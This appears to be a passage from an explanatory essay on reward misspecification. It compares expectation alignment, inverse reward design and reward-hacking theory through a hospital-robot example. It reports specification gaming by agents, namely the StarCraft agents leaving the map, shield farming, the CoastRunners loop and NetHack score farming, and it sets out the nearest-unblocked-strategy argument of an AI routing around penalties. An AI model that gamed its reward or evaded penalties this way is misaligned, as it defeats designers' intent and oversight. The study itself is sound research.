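*Expectation Alignment* extends the theory to Markov decision processes. Each expectation in the user's expectation set, Eᴴ, has the form ⟨Sₑ, O, k⟩, where Sₑ is a set of states, O is a comparison such as "=" or ">", and k is a number. The expectation limits the occupancy frequency of those states, which is how often a policy visits them, with later visits counting for less. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, for example, one visit on the third move counts as 0.9³ = 0.729.

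A hospital user who minds about the store has two expectations:

- ⟨{ward}, >, 0⟩, meaning that the robot visits the ward.
- ⟨{sterile store}, =, 0⟩, meaning that it never enters the store.

Mechergui and Sreedharan give two reasons why handing over this list instead of a reward may not work. The list may be very long, while a reward can be a few lines of code. The user may also leave out states that they wrongly think are impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. The store is one such state, because the user thinks no robot can get there from the pharmacy. It still belongs in Eᴴ, which contains everything the user wants from the behaviour, whether or not they would think to write it down.

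The user then has to predict what a reward will lead to. The planning function, Pᴴ, gives the set of policies the user thinks the robot might choose. For the original hospital reward, that set contains only corridor A.

A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy in that set meets every expectation in the user's model. The hospital reward is human-sufficient because corridor A leads to the ward without passing through the store. A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model breaks an expectation in that model. The hospital reward is misspecified because the optimal policy in Dᴿ is the tunnel run.

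The robot should look for an *expectation-aligned* policy, one that meets all the expectations in Dᴿ, or recognise that there isn't one. Corridor A qualifies. Corridor B also qualifies, despite taking four minutes longer, because the definition doesn't require a high score on the stated reward. If the user doesn't mind about the store, Eᴴ contains only the ward, so the tunnel run is expectation-aligned too and the reward is not misspecified.

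Under these definitions, a misspecified reward always involves a wrong model or a wrong prediction. If the user's model is the same as the robot's and the user correctly predicts every optimal policy, then a reward that satisfies the user is safe to optimise, because the robot will choose from the policies the user checked. This follows from the definitions and is not a discovery about real failures. The designers who rewarded the height of a red block's bottom face, for example, presumably knew that blocks can be turned over. Under these definitions, their mistake was to predict the wrong policy, but it could equally be described as writing the wrong reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan also set aside slips such as a bug in the reward's code.

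Mechergui and Sreedharan note that the two models don't have to share the same states, as long as every robot state corresponds to some state in the user's model. The definition therefore covers users whose model of the building is less detailed. But a user who has no concept of a sterile store can't have an expectation about entering it, so the definition is hard to apply when the user is completely unaware of a relevant possibility.

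### Is there a "true" reward?

Mechergui and Sreedharan reject the assumption, made by many methods for handling bad objectives, that the user has a true reward in mind but states it inaccurately. Their Theorem 1 concerns pairs of models in which every human-sufficient reward is misspecified for the robot.

The proof uses a machine with two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the machine can't act after pressing either. Its supervisor believes that the left switch is the safe one, when in fact the right one is. To get the result they want in their own model, the supervisor must choose a reward that makes pressing left optimal. The machine then presses left and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that made it press right would look wrong to the supervisor.

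The proof works if the supervisor can reward only switch presses. Mechergui and Sreedharan define rewards on pairs of a state and an action, and the end states allow no actions, so the supervisor can set only two rewards, one for pressing left and one for pressing right. Whatever values the supervisor picks, if pressing left is optimal in one model, it is optimal in the other.

But a supervisor who wants the machine to reach the safe state could reward it for doing so. Suppose the machine earns +1 for arriving in the safe state and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9.

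| Action | Score in the supervisor's model | Score in the machine's model |
|---|---|---|
| Press left | 0.9 | 0 |
| Press right | 0 | 0.9 |

The supervisor predicts that the machine will reach safety by pressing left, but it gets there by pressing right. The reward is human-sufficient and not misspecified, so the two-switch example doesn't prove the theorem when arriving in a state can earn a reward. Rewarding arrival in a state is common, and Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states in their own experiments.

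Forbidding actions in the end states also conflicts with the definition of an expectation. The occupancy of a state is the sum of the occupancies of the actions taken in it. If the safe state has no actions, its occupancy is always zero, so no policy could meet the expectation of visiting it. Adding a "stay here" action fixes this, but the supervisor can then attach the +1 to that action.

The same solution works for every finite task with one goal state and a list of states to avoid, as long as some policy in each model meets the expectations. The agent gets +1 for each step in the goal state and −M for each step in a state to avoid. It can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) from the goal. Let ε be the smallest nonzero occupancy of the states to avoid under any policy in either model. If M is greater than 1/(ε(1 − γ)), every policy that enters one of those states has a negative score. A policy that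 meets the expectations has a positive score, so the optimal policies in both models reach the goal and avoid every state on the list.

### An example that does prove the theorem

Theorem 1 is still true. It holds trivially when the robot cannot meet the expectations. It can also hold when both models contain a suitable policy, but the example needs two places to visit.

Suppose the robot must stop at a nurse's desk and then go to the ward, where it stays. At the start it has two buttons, one leading to the desk and the other straight to the ward. At the desk it has two more, one leading to the ward and the other keeping it at the desk. In each pair, the user thinks each button does what the other one does.

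Let p be the reward for the starting button that the user thinks leads to the desk, and q the reward for the other starting button. Let r₁ be the reward for the desk button that the user thinks leads to the ward, and r₂ the reward for the other desk button. V is the total discounted reward from the ward onwards. For a single reward to work in both models, it must satisfy these conditions:

- **At the start.** Going to the desk must be best, which requires p + γ(r₁ + γV) ≥ q + γV in the user's model and q + γ(r₂ + γV) > p + γV in the robot's. Adding the two gives r₁ + r₂ > 2(1 − γ)V.
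- **At the desk.** Moving on must be best, which requires r₁ + γV ≥ r₂/(1 − γ) in the user's model and r₂ + γV > r₁/(1 − γ) in the robot's. Adding the two gives r₁ + r₂ < 2(1 − γ)V.

The sum r₁ + r₂ can't be both greater and less than the same number, so no such reward exists, no matter what reward the agent gets in the ward. The conditions for the robot are strict inequalities because the reward would be misspecified if a bad policy tied for best.

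Even this conflict depends on the kind of reward the user is allowed to write. If a reward can also depend on the next state, the user can write one that works in both models by giving points for moving from the start to the desk, whichever button the robot pressed, and fewer points for being in the ward.

### What the user's model leaves undecided

Even if a reward works in both models, the user may not be able to find it. In the hospital, a user could attach any penalty to the sterile store without changing what they expect to happen.

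| Penalty for entering the store | Best plan in the user's model | Tunnel score in the robot's model | Robot's best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corridor A, 10 points | 16 | Tunnel |
| 7 | Corridor A, 10 points | 9 | Corridor A |
| 1,000 | Corridor A, 10 points | −984 | Corridor A |

All three rewards are human-sufficient. A user who checks them carefully will find no difference between them and has good reason to choose the simplest, which has no penalty.

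A theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a more general form of this problem for systems that learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. Some learning methods can't distinguish two reward functions that give each action the same average reward in the training environment. With these methods, if an action's consequences change in the new environment, its learned reward there can be any number. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result and shows that an action's advantage over the alternatives can also take any value.

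The theorem is about learning from data, but we can treat the user's model as the training environment. We can't infer the value of entering the store from how the user judges plans in Dᴴ, where nobody reaches it. This supports a weaker claim than Mechergui and Sreedharan's. A true reward may exist, but the user's stated reward and their predictions in Dᴴ don't determine it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also conclude that Theorem 1 rules out inverse reward design, a method that treats the stated reward as evidence about a true one. This is too strong, because one reward can sometimes serve in both models, as the +1 for the safe state does. Their argument that expectations carry over from one model to the other is more convincing. "Reach the safe state" means the same thing whichever switch leads there, unlike "press the left switch". A user who rewards pressing the left switch treats a means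 as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing the two leads to very poor results by the true reward. Expectations and rewards both avoid this mistake when they are about outcomes.

### Deciding what to ask

The robot can't see the expectation set, but it can use the stated reward to narrow down what might be in it. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user correctly works out all the optimal plans in Dᴴ and was satisfied with every one of them. None of those plans can then visit a state the user wants to avoid, and all of them must visit every state the user wants visited. This gives two lists of candidates:

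F̂ = {states that no user-optimal plan visits}, Ĝ = {states that every user-optimal plan visits}

F̂ contains all the forbidden states and usually many harmless ones, while Ĝ contains all the wanted states and usually many that lie on the way to them. Identifying forbidden and wanted states by their low and high rewards would be less reliable, because people often give points for intermediate steps and none for states they think the robot will never reach or is certain to reach.

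The robot then searches its own model for a policy that avoids everything in F̂ and visits everything in Ĝ. If it finds one, it follows it without asking the user anything. Otherwise, it looks for the policy that departs least from the two lists and asks "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" about the states where that policy departs from them. If the user says yes, the state becomes a firm requirement. If they say no, the robot removes it from the list and searches again. It stops when it finds a policy, runs out of states to ask about, or learns that the requirements are impossible to meet.

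Each step is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The printed version mistakenly requires the occupancy of a wanted state to be at least zero, which is true of every policy. The text makes clear that the robot has to visit the state.

In the hospital, the only user-optimal plan is corridor A. Ĝ contains the pharmacy, corridor A and the ward, and F̂ contains everywhere else, including corridor B, the tunnel and the store. Corridor A is open, so the robot takes it and never mentions the tunnel. This protects a user who cares about the store, but a user who doesn't care loses 6 points on every trip. Neither user learns that the tunnel is open.

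The robot asks only when the user's plan has stopped working. If cleaners have closed corridor A, it may ask whether it must avoid corridor B or whether it must avoid the tunnel and the store, depending on which route departs less from the lists. The algorithm was designed to find a policy certain to be acceptable and has no step for reporting an opportunity.

It is also sensitive to mistakes about what the user believes. Suppose the robot wrongly thinks the user knows that the tunnel is open. It calculates that the tunnel run is the user's optimal plan, because it scores 16. Every optimal plan then passes through the store, so the store moves from F̂ to Ĝ. The robot takes the tunnel without asking and treats entering the store as something the user may want.

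An appendix to the paper allows for users who don't reason perfectly. It uses a common model of human choice in which the probability that a person picks a policy rises with the policy's value V, in proportion to e^(βV), and β measures how reliably the person picks good policies. The robot can no longer assume that the user expected an optimal plan, so both lists of candidates become longer.

### Tests in grid worlds

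Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes with five random layouts. The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding randomly chosen squares, and the simulated user was wrong about part of the grid. For comparison, they ran a modified form of inverse reward design. It gave a high reward to every state in Ĝ and a negative reward to every state in F̂, then found an optimal policy without asking any questions.

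| Domain | What the user may be wrong about | Average questions, by grid size | Average expectations the comparison method broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | A movable walkway | 2.2 to 14.25 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 2.4 to 11.75 | 1.4 to 6 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot may use | 1.4 to 4.44 | 1 to 1.42 |
| Puddle | Where the puddles and other terrain are | 2.44 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
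| Maze | Which paths exist | 1.66 to 7.5 | 1 to 1.46 |

The number of questions was small compared with the number of squares. One walkway grid with 121 squares needed an average of 14.25 questions. Problems in the slowest group took about 225 seconds on average.

They also tried minimax-regret querying, which chooses questions to limit the worst loss the user could suffer. It solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, because it had to calculate an exponentially growing number of candidate policies. They had set it to treat every feature of the grid as unknown, which is a demanding setting.

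The query algorithm violated no expectations, but its design guarantees this when the answers are right, and here a program answered every question from the true list. The comparison method was a simplified version of inverse reward design that couldn't ask questions and didn't estimate how probable each possible reward was. The results therefore show that a few well-chosen questions are valuable, but not that inverse reward design fails because there is no true reward. Every task had one goal and a list of squares to avoid, with rewards on states, so a single reward that worked in both models existed whenever both models allowed an acceptable route. The comparison method didn't know which of its many candidates the user cared about.

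The tests also gave the robot the user's exact model, which a real hospital robot would have to estimate.

### Uncertain beliefs and unreliable answers

The later paper *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* relaxes some of these assumptions, replacing the single known user model with a set of possible ones. It deals with subgoals the user leaves out because they seem inevitable, like the nurse's signature. For example, a tourist who wants to see the city centre on the way to a museum won't ask for it if they don't know about the metro and think every route passes through the centre. This is closely related to silent exclusion, because passing through the centre seems inevitable only to someone who thinks no route avoids it.

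For each possible user model, the robot collects the states that every successful route must pass through. It then looks for combinations of these states that it can achieve, and tries to find an acceptable policy by asking the user as few questions as possible. In mazes with 64 states, it asked an average of 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every candidate. In a four-room building of the same size, it saved no questions. Preparing the questions took about five minutes even in these small worlds.

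In a study also reported in the paper, 54 people compared a robot that asked one targeted question with one that asked about every location or action, and 68.5% would have bought the robot that asked a single question. The preference was stronger for a tour guide, where the alternative asked 22 questions, than for an office assistant, where it asked five and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

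The algorithm in this paper still assumes that people answer correctly, but participants' answers matched the best execution of the task only 68.1% of the time. Nearly everyone's answer to a question about loading coffee beans failed to match. Some of the mismatched answers may reflect what people wanted and others a misunderstanding of what the robot could do, and the study can't fully separate the two. A robot that turned every answer into a firm requirement, as the grid-world algorithm does, could protect a preference the user doesn't have or treat a place the user wanted it to avoid as allowed.

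Changing the environment is another way to reduce the mismatch. In *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026) measure the difference between the state a robot reaches and the state its user expected, then look for the smallest set of changes to the environment that reduces it. The hospital could lock the tunnel, for example. The user's belief would then be true, and the robot's best plan would be to take corridor A, without any change to the reward. But the hospital would lose a faster route it might have wanted to use.

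Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can find hidden goals. In their opening example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the user's current account, emptying it and causing overdraft fees.

In the experiments, each language model received the robot's and the user's versions of a planning problem, the user's plan and an incomplete goal. The simulated user had some false beliefs about the starting state, and the plan worked only in the user's version of the problem. None of the language models asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence that they wouldn't ask a real user, because they were instructed to name the goals and nobody was there to reply.

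The best result came from Qwen3.5-27B on Rovers, a set of problems about planetary exploration. It found 75% of the hidden conditions, and in 56% of the problems it found all of them without adding any false ones. Gemma-4-26B did this in only 8% of the problems about satellites. These are fairly small open-weight models, so the strongest systems may do better.

When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions, the effect depended on the model and the type of problem. In Blocksworld, the share of problems in which Gemma got the whole goal right rose from 13% to 42% with one prompt wording and from 11% to 47% with another. In Rovers, Qwen's share fell from 52% to 37% and from 43% to 32%. Qwen had become much more likely to add conditions that the user didn't have.

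Another language model played the user. It had access to the true goals and often listed them outright, which made the task easier than intended. At other times it mixed correct answers with false statements, such as the claim that the goals in the problem file were complete.

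## Specification gaming as an error in the reward

A hospital user who minds about the sterile store could draw a simpler conclusion from the tunnel run than Mechergui and Sreedharan do: the reward was wrong. It gave 16 points to a delivery that the user would have scored below 10. This is the more familiar explanation of specification gaming, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. The user cares about outcomes.
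2. A correct reward would score every outcome the agent could bring about, including outcomes nobody foresaw.
3. The stated reward gave one of those outcomes the wrong score, and the agent brought it about.
4. The fault was therefore in the reward.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) puts these premises into mathematical form. A true reward, r*, gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, regardless of how the outcome came about. The paper assumes r* is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a stand-in. It also assumes that, given r*, the stand-in is statistically independent of the environment. The independence assumption conflicts with Mechergui and Sreedharan's account, in which users choose a reward by predicting its effects. The hospital user's beliefs about the building are mostly true, so the building influences the reward they write.

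The argument works only if the outcome includes the robot's trip through the store, because the medicine reaches the ward by either route. Including the trip is natural if the user worries about contamination, but less so if they simply think that nobody should carry deliveries through a sterile store.

It is also unclear what the correct score would be when the user has never heard of the tunnel. A defender of the argument can say that r* is the score the user would give after learning about it, but that score may depend on whether the user also learns where the tunnel leads.

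Mechergui and Sreedharan's Theorem 1 concerns pairs of models where no single reward works in both. It doesn't refute the argument, because a true reward only has to be right for the real hospital.

### The stated reward as evidence

If there is a true reward, a robot can try to infer it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the one they have in mind. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary score, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight in.

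Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. Let φ(ξ) list the features of a trajectory ξ, such as how many squares of grass it crosses. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote for these features, w* her true weights, and M̃ the world she had in mind. Then:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

The average, E, is over the trajectories Alice expects Rob to take in M̃ when it follows w̃, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights w:

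P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average of the feature lists from those trajectories, P(w) is Rob's belief before seeing the reward, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice might have written.

M̃ contains no lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), and the weight on lava drops out. If Rob's initial beliefs treat the weights as independent, Rob learns nothing about lava from the reward. Alice's omission of a lava penalty isn't evidence that lava is safe, because the penalty would have changed nothing in the world she was thinking of.

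In the hospital, Dᴴ takes the place of M̃. Suppose the robot thinks the user's true penalty for entering the store is equally likely to be 0 or 7. The stated reward leaves these odds unchanged, since no plan in Dᴴ reaches the store. The tunnel is then worth 16 or 9 points, an average of 12.5, and corridor A is worth 10. Because the penalty remains uncertain, the robot's choice depends on how cautious it is. It takes the tunnel if it maximises the average and corridor A if it plans for the worst case.

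Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning in their experiments. Their simulated designer wrote a reward for a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then had to cross maps with 5% lava. The robot that planned for the worst case entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 noisy sensor readings. Every method did worse when the robot first classified each square as a familiar kind of terrain, because it could mistake lava for the target.

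In another test, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot drove to them if they were closer, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot like this would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest having it ask the designer.

Inverse reward design assumes that there is a true reward, but it also uses two models, one of the world the designer had in mind and one of the world the robot is in. The error in the reward comes from the difference between them. The disagreement between inverse reward design and Mechergui and Sreedharan is therefore fairly narrow. In both accounts, what the user wants stays the same when the facts turn out differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent it as a reward, and Mechergui and Sreedharan represent it as a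 set of expectations.

### When one reward can stand in for another

A stated reward can differ from the true one and still be safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that a policy π earns under two rewards. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

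J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score on one reward and lowers it on the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, leaving the kitchen out of the stated reward is safe, because a truly worse choice never scores higher. Rewarding only the attic isn't safe, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are truly worth twice as much.

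The first reward also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Reward that omits the kitchen | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the bedroom nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one gives every policy the same score. But if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, a reward can usually leave out some distinctions safely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the theorem for finite lists, which rules out one degenerate case.

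Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of true and stated rewards as hackable even if they conflict only over some complicated policy that does very well on the true reward but poorly on the stated one. An agent optimising the stated reward would be unlikely to find such a policy. Optimising the stated reward in a hackable pair could therefore make things worse, but won't necessarily do so.

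Whether a pair of rewards is hackable depends on the environment, and in the hospital the answer differs between the robot's model and the user's. Suppose the user's true reward includes a penalty of 7 for entering the store. In the robot's model, the tunnel beats corridor A by 16 to 10 under the stated reward but loses by 9 to 10 under the true reward, so the pair is hackable. In the user's model, no policy reaches the store, so the two rewards give every policy the same score and the pair is unhackable. (Skalse and colleagues assume that every state is reachable, so strictly one has to remove the store from Dᴴ.) A user who applied this definition using their own model would therefore find nothing wrong with their reward.

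### Two repairs with the same best plan

Someone who only watches the robot can't tell which explanation is right. The best plan is corridor A, with 10 points, whether an engineer deletes the tunnel from the robot's map or leaves it there and deducts more than 6 points for using it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a general connection between the two kinds of fault. The paper calls two transition models *exploitable* if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Tᴴ and Tᴿ are exploitable because corridor A ranks above the tunnel in one and below it in the other. Whenever two models are exploitable, a second reward also exists that reverses the ranking without any change to the transitions.

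The new reward is how often the robot visits each state and takes each action on the corridor A route, minus the same counts for the tunnel route. This gives the robot points for whatever it does more of on the corridor A route and takes points away for whatever it does more of on the tunnel route.

The reverse isn't always possible. Suppose one reward gives a point for every press of a red button and another gives a point for every press of a blue one. An agent would press a different button under each reward, but no false belief about where the buttons lead could produce this difference, because neither reward depends on where they lead.

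One can therefore redescribe any reversal caused by a mistaken model as a reward error, though the converse doesn't hold. This doesn't show that reward error is the better explanation, because we can't infer the cause of a particular reversal from a description that fits all of them. The constructed reward also only has to reverse one pair of plans, and may not be a reward that anyone wants.

The same ambiguity affects real cases, such as the StarCraft II agents that ran out of bounds and left the fighting to the game's built-in AI. In an account that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the rewards were rising and training seemed to be going to plan until the team looked at what the agents were doing.

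Dharna and colleagues call the case a weakness in the environment. This label reflects which repair the researchers chose, but it doesn't establish why the agents left.

Dharna and colleagues class another case from the same project the opposite way, as a flawed objective. The agents earned points for damaging an enemy's health or shields, and some enemy units could regrow their shields. Instead of destroying these units, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. But a designer could also have stopped this by switching off the regrowth, which would have made it look like a flaw in the environment.

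### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Watching the user doesn't settle the dispute either, because a user who always takes corridor A might want to save time and believe the tunnel is sealed, or might know the tunnel is open and want to stay out of the store.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into policies. The planner contains all the person's reasoning and biases, and they mention false beliefs among the causes of irrational behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. Three explanations always fit:

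- The person has no preferences and a planner that produces π whatever the reward.
- The person gets a point for each action that π prescribes and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses a point for each of those actions and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the three explanations above are among the simplest available. A sensible explanation is also about as simple as its exact opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of what the sensible explanation says they want, and plans to get the reverse of what they want.

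More observation may not resolve the ambiguity, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that watching the person in many other tasks may not resolve it either. The observer also needs what they call normative assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, such as "hospital staff want to save time". These assumptions can't come from observation alone.

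Some assumptions about which options a person considered make the problem worse. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines a robot that is wrong about these options. In its example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more. Similarly, a robot that thinks the hospital user considered the tunnel will take their use of corridor A as evidence that they dislike the tunnel.

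Freedman and colleagues simulated this in grid worlds with lava. In most cases, the mistake didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to make the outcome worse. The largest losses came when the robot and the person each had options the other lacked, and the best option was one only the robot had considered. A new route is also an option only the robot has considered, and it is sometimes the best one.

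One can make progress by starting with tasks where the person's goal is known, which *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls a pragmatic solution. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use this approach in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* to infer people's mistaken beliefs about how the world works. They assume that people act nearly optimally given what they believe. They look for the transition function that best explains people's actions on tasks with known rewards, then use it to infer what people want on other tasks.

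The method needs several known tasks with different goals to infer what the person believes. With only one, a belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person does. In a simulated grid world, this two-stage method recovered accurate rewards from a user with false beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

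Reddy and colleagues also tested their method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then computed the effect each player expected their action to have, and chose the action that would come closest to producing that effect in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

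The study was small, and the method represented beliefs about continuous tasks with at most seven numbers, far fewer than a map of a hospital would need. But a robot could apply the same idea to the tunnel. Suppose the user is hurrying to the linen room, which opens off the tunnel before the store. If they still walk the long way round, they probably believe the tunnel is sealed, because a dislike of the store wouldn't explain the detour. To infer this, the robot has to assume that they want to be quick.

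### Telling the user, or changing the world

Another way to separate the explanations is to tell the user about the tunnel, including where it leads, and see what they revise. A user who says "I thought it was sealed, go ahead" has changed their beliefs and kept their objective, so the reward was right and the false belief fully explains their surprise. If the user adds a penalty for the store, the stated reward lacked something they care about.

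The second reply doesn't rule out model mismatch. Mechergui and Sreedharan could say that a user who believed the tunnel was sealed had no need for the penalty. To decide between the explanations, we also need to ask what reward the user would have written if they had known the facts. If they would have included the penalty, the false belief caused the omission. If they would have written the same reward anyway, the mistake was in turning what they wanted into a reward.

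The user may not be able to answer this reliably once they know what happened. A test that changes the world relies less on their memory. Economists separate preferences from beliefs for a similar reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had varied too little for past behaviour alone to show what a lower one would do, so researchers estimated what car owners wanted and calculated how people with those preferences would behave under other tax rates.

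The two repairs to the hospital robot also make different predictions when the building changes:

| Change to the hospital | Robot with a penalty of 7 for entering the store | Robot with the tunnel deleted from its map |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor A (10) | Corridor A (10) |
| Corridor A closes | Tunnel (9) | Corridor B (6) |
| The store moves elsewhere | Tunnel (16) | Corridor A (10) |
| A new door opens a five-minute route through the store | Corridor A (10) | New route (15) |

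Neither the penalty of 7 nor the deleted tunnel will satisfy a user who never wants a robot in the store. The penalty is too small to keep the robot out when corridor A closes. The deleted tunnel makes the robot waste time after the store has moved, and doesn't keep it out of the store when the new door opens. A penalty of 1,000 and an expectation that the robot never enters the store both give this user what they want in all four rows. Repairs that describe the outcome the user cares about therefore do better on the test than repairs that block one route, but the test can't be used to distinguish a large enough penalty from an expectation.

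Some theoretical results support changing the environment to learn what a person wants. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for a standard model of slightly random choice, a person's optimal behaviour under two sufficiently different sets of transitions determines their reward up to a constant. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experimenter rearranges a maze to learn as much as possible about what someone wants. But a person can behave optimally in a rearranged maze only if they know about the changes. If they have false beliefs about the maze, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies again.

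The StarCraft researchers could apply the same test. If the agents found that standing still also handed control to the built-in AI, repairing the boundary wouldn't stop them, but penalizing the handover would. Foerster says the task was to train agents to control the army, so the penalty is closer to what the researchers wanted. By this test, the case is at least partly a reward error, despite its label. Foerster doesn't say whether anyone knew beforehand that leaving the area would trigger the handover, so we can't tell whether better information would have led to a better reward.

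### When the designer has the facts

Model mismatch is a weaker explanation when nothing about the task was hidden from the designer. OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players are supposed to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but they also get points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

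The researchers had chosen the score as the reward and could play the game themselves. They write, in the blog post that Dharna and colleagues quote, that they had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. They may not have noticed the lagoon. But a designer could have known the position and timing of every target and still used the score, without working out that circling would beat finishing. On learning what the boat did, this designer would have to change the objective rather than correct a fact about the game.

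Under Mechergui and Sreedharan's definitions, this is a wrong prediction, like the flipped red block. But the two models of the game are then identical, so a difference between them can't explain it. A simpler explanation is that the reward was for points, but the designer wanted a finished race.

Changing the course would fix less than changing the reward, which supports treating the circling as an error in the reward. Dharna and colleagues think the agent probably wouldn't have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon, and they conclude that designers have to consider the reward and the environment together. But moving the targets would repair only this course, and the agent might find another loop on the next one. A reward for finishing ahead of the other boats would express the designer's goal on any course.

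A correct reward can still be useless for training. In the game NetHack, the goal is to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for this learns nothing. Designers therefore often use the game's score, which rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. This is a reward error by any definition, but the designers knew that the score wasn't the goal and used it because they needed a reward that was easier to learn from.

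### Why penalties for single routes fail

The obvious way to correct the reward is to penalise the bad route, but the user can penalise only the routes they know about. Suppose the hospital deducts 7 points for using the service tunnel, and that two other passages, also unknown to the user, lead through the same store in 5 and 6 minutes. The robot switches to the 5-minute passage, which scores 15. The user penalises that one too, and the robot switches to the 6-minute passage, which scores 14. It returns to corridor A only after a third penalty. The user learns about each passage only after the robot has used it.

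Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a general argument that this will happen. When a penalty blocks an agent's best plan, the next best is often a very similar plan that barely avoids the penalty, because whatever made the first plan score well is usually true of similar plans. In the page's example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. The AI then turns to cocaine, to a new drug that isn't on the list of penalised drugs, to paying people to administer heroin, and to advertising heroin. Each time it becomes more capable, it finds options that the existing penalties don't cover.

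The argument depends on three conditions. The agent must search for whatever best achieves its goal. The domain must be too complicated for anyone to list all the similar plans, unlike noughts and crosses. And the agent must lack an exact test of what people value. A chess program doesn't need a growing list of forbidden moves, because the rules define a win exactly.

Model mismatch plays a role even when the reward is at fault, because users can only penalise routes they know about. A more capable agent will keep finding routes they haven't penalised. A single penalty of 7 for entering the store would have covered all three passages, lowering their scores to 9, 8 and 7. But the user would then have to define "entering the store" well enough to cover an airlock, a shared corridor or a hatch through which the robot could pass the medicine.

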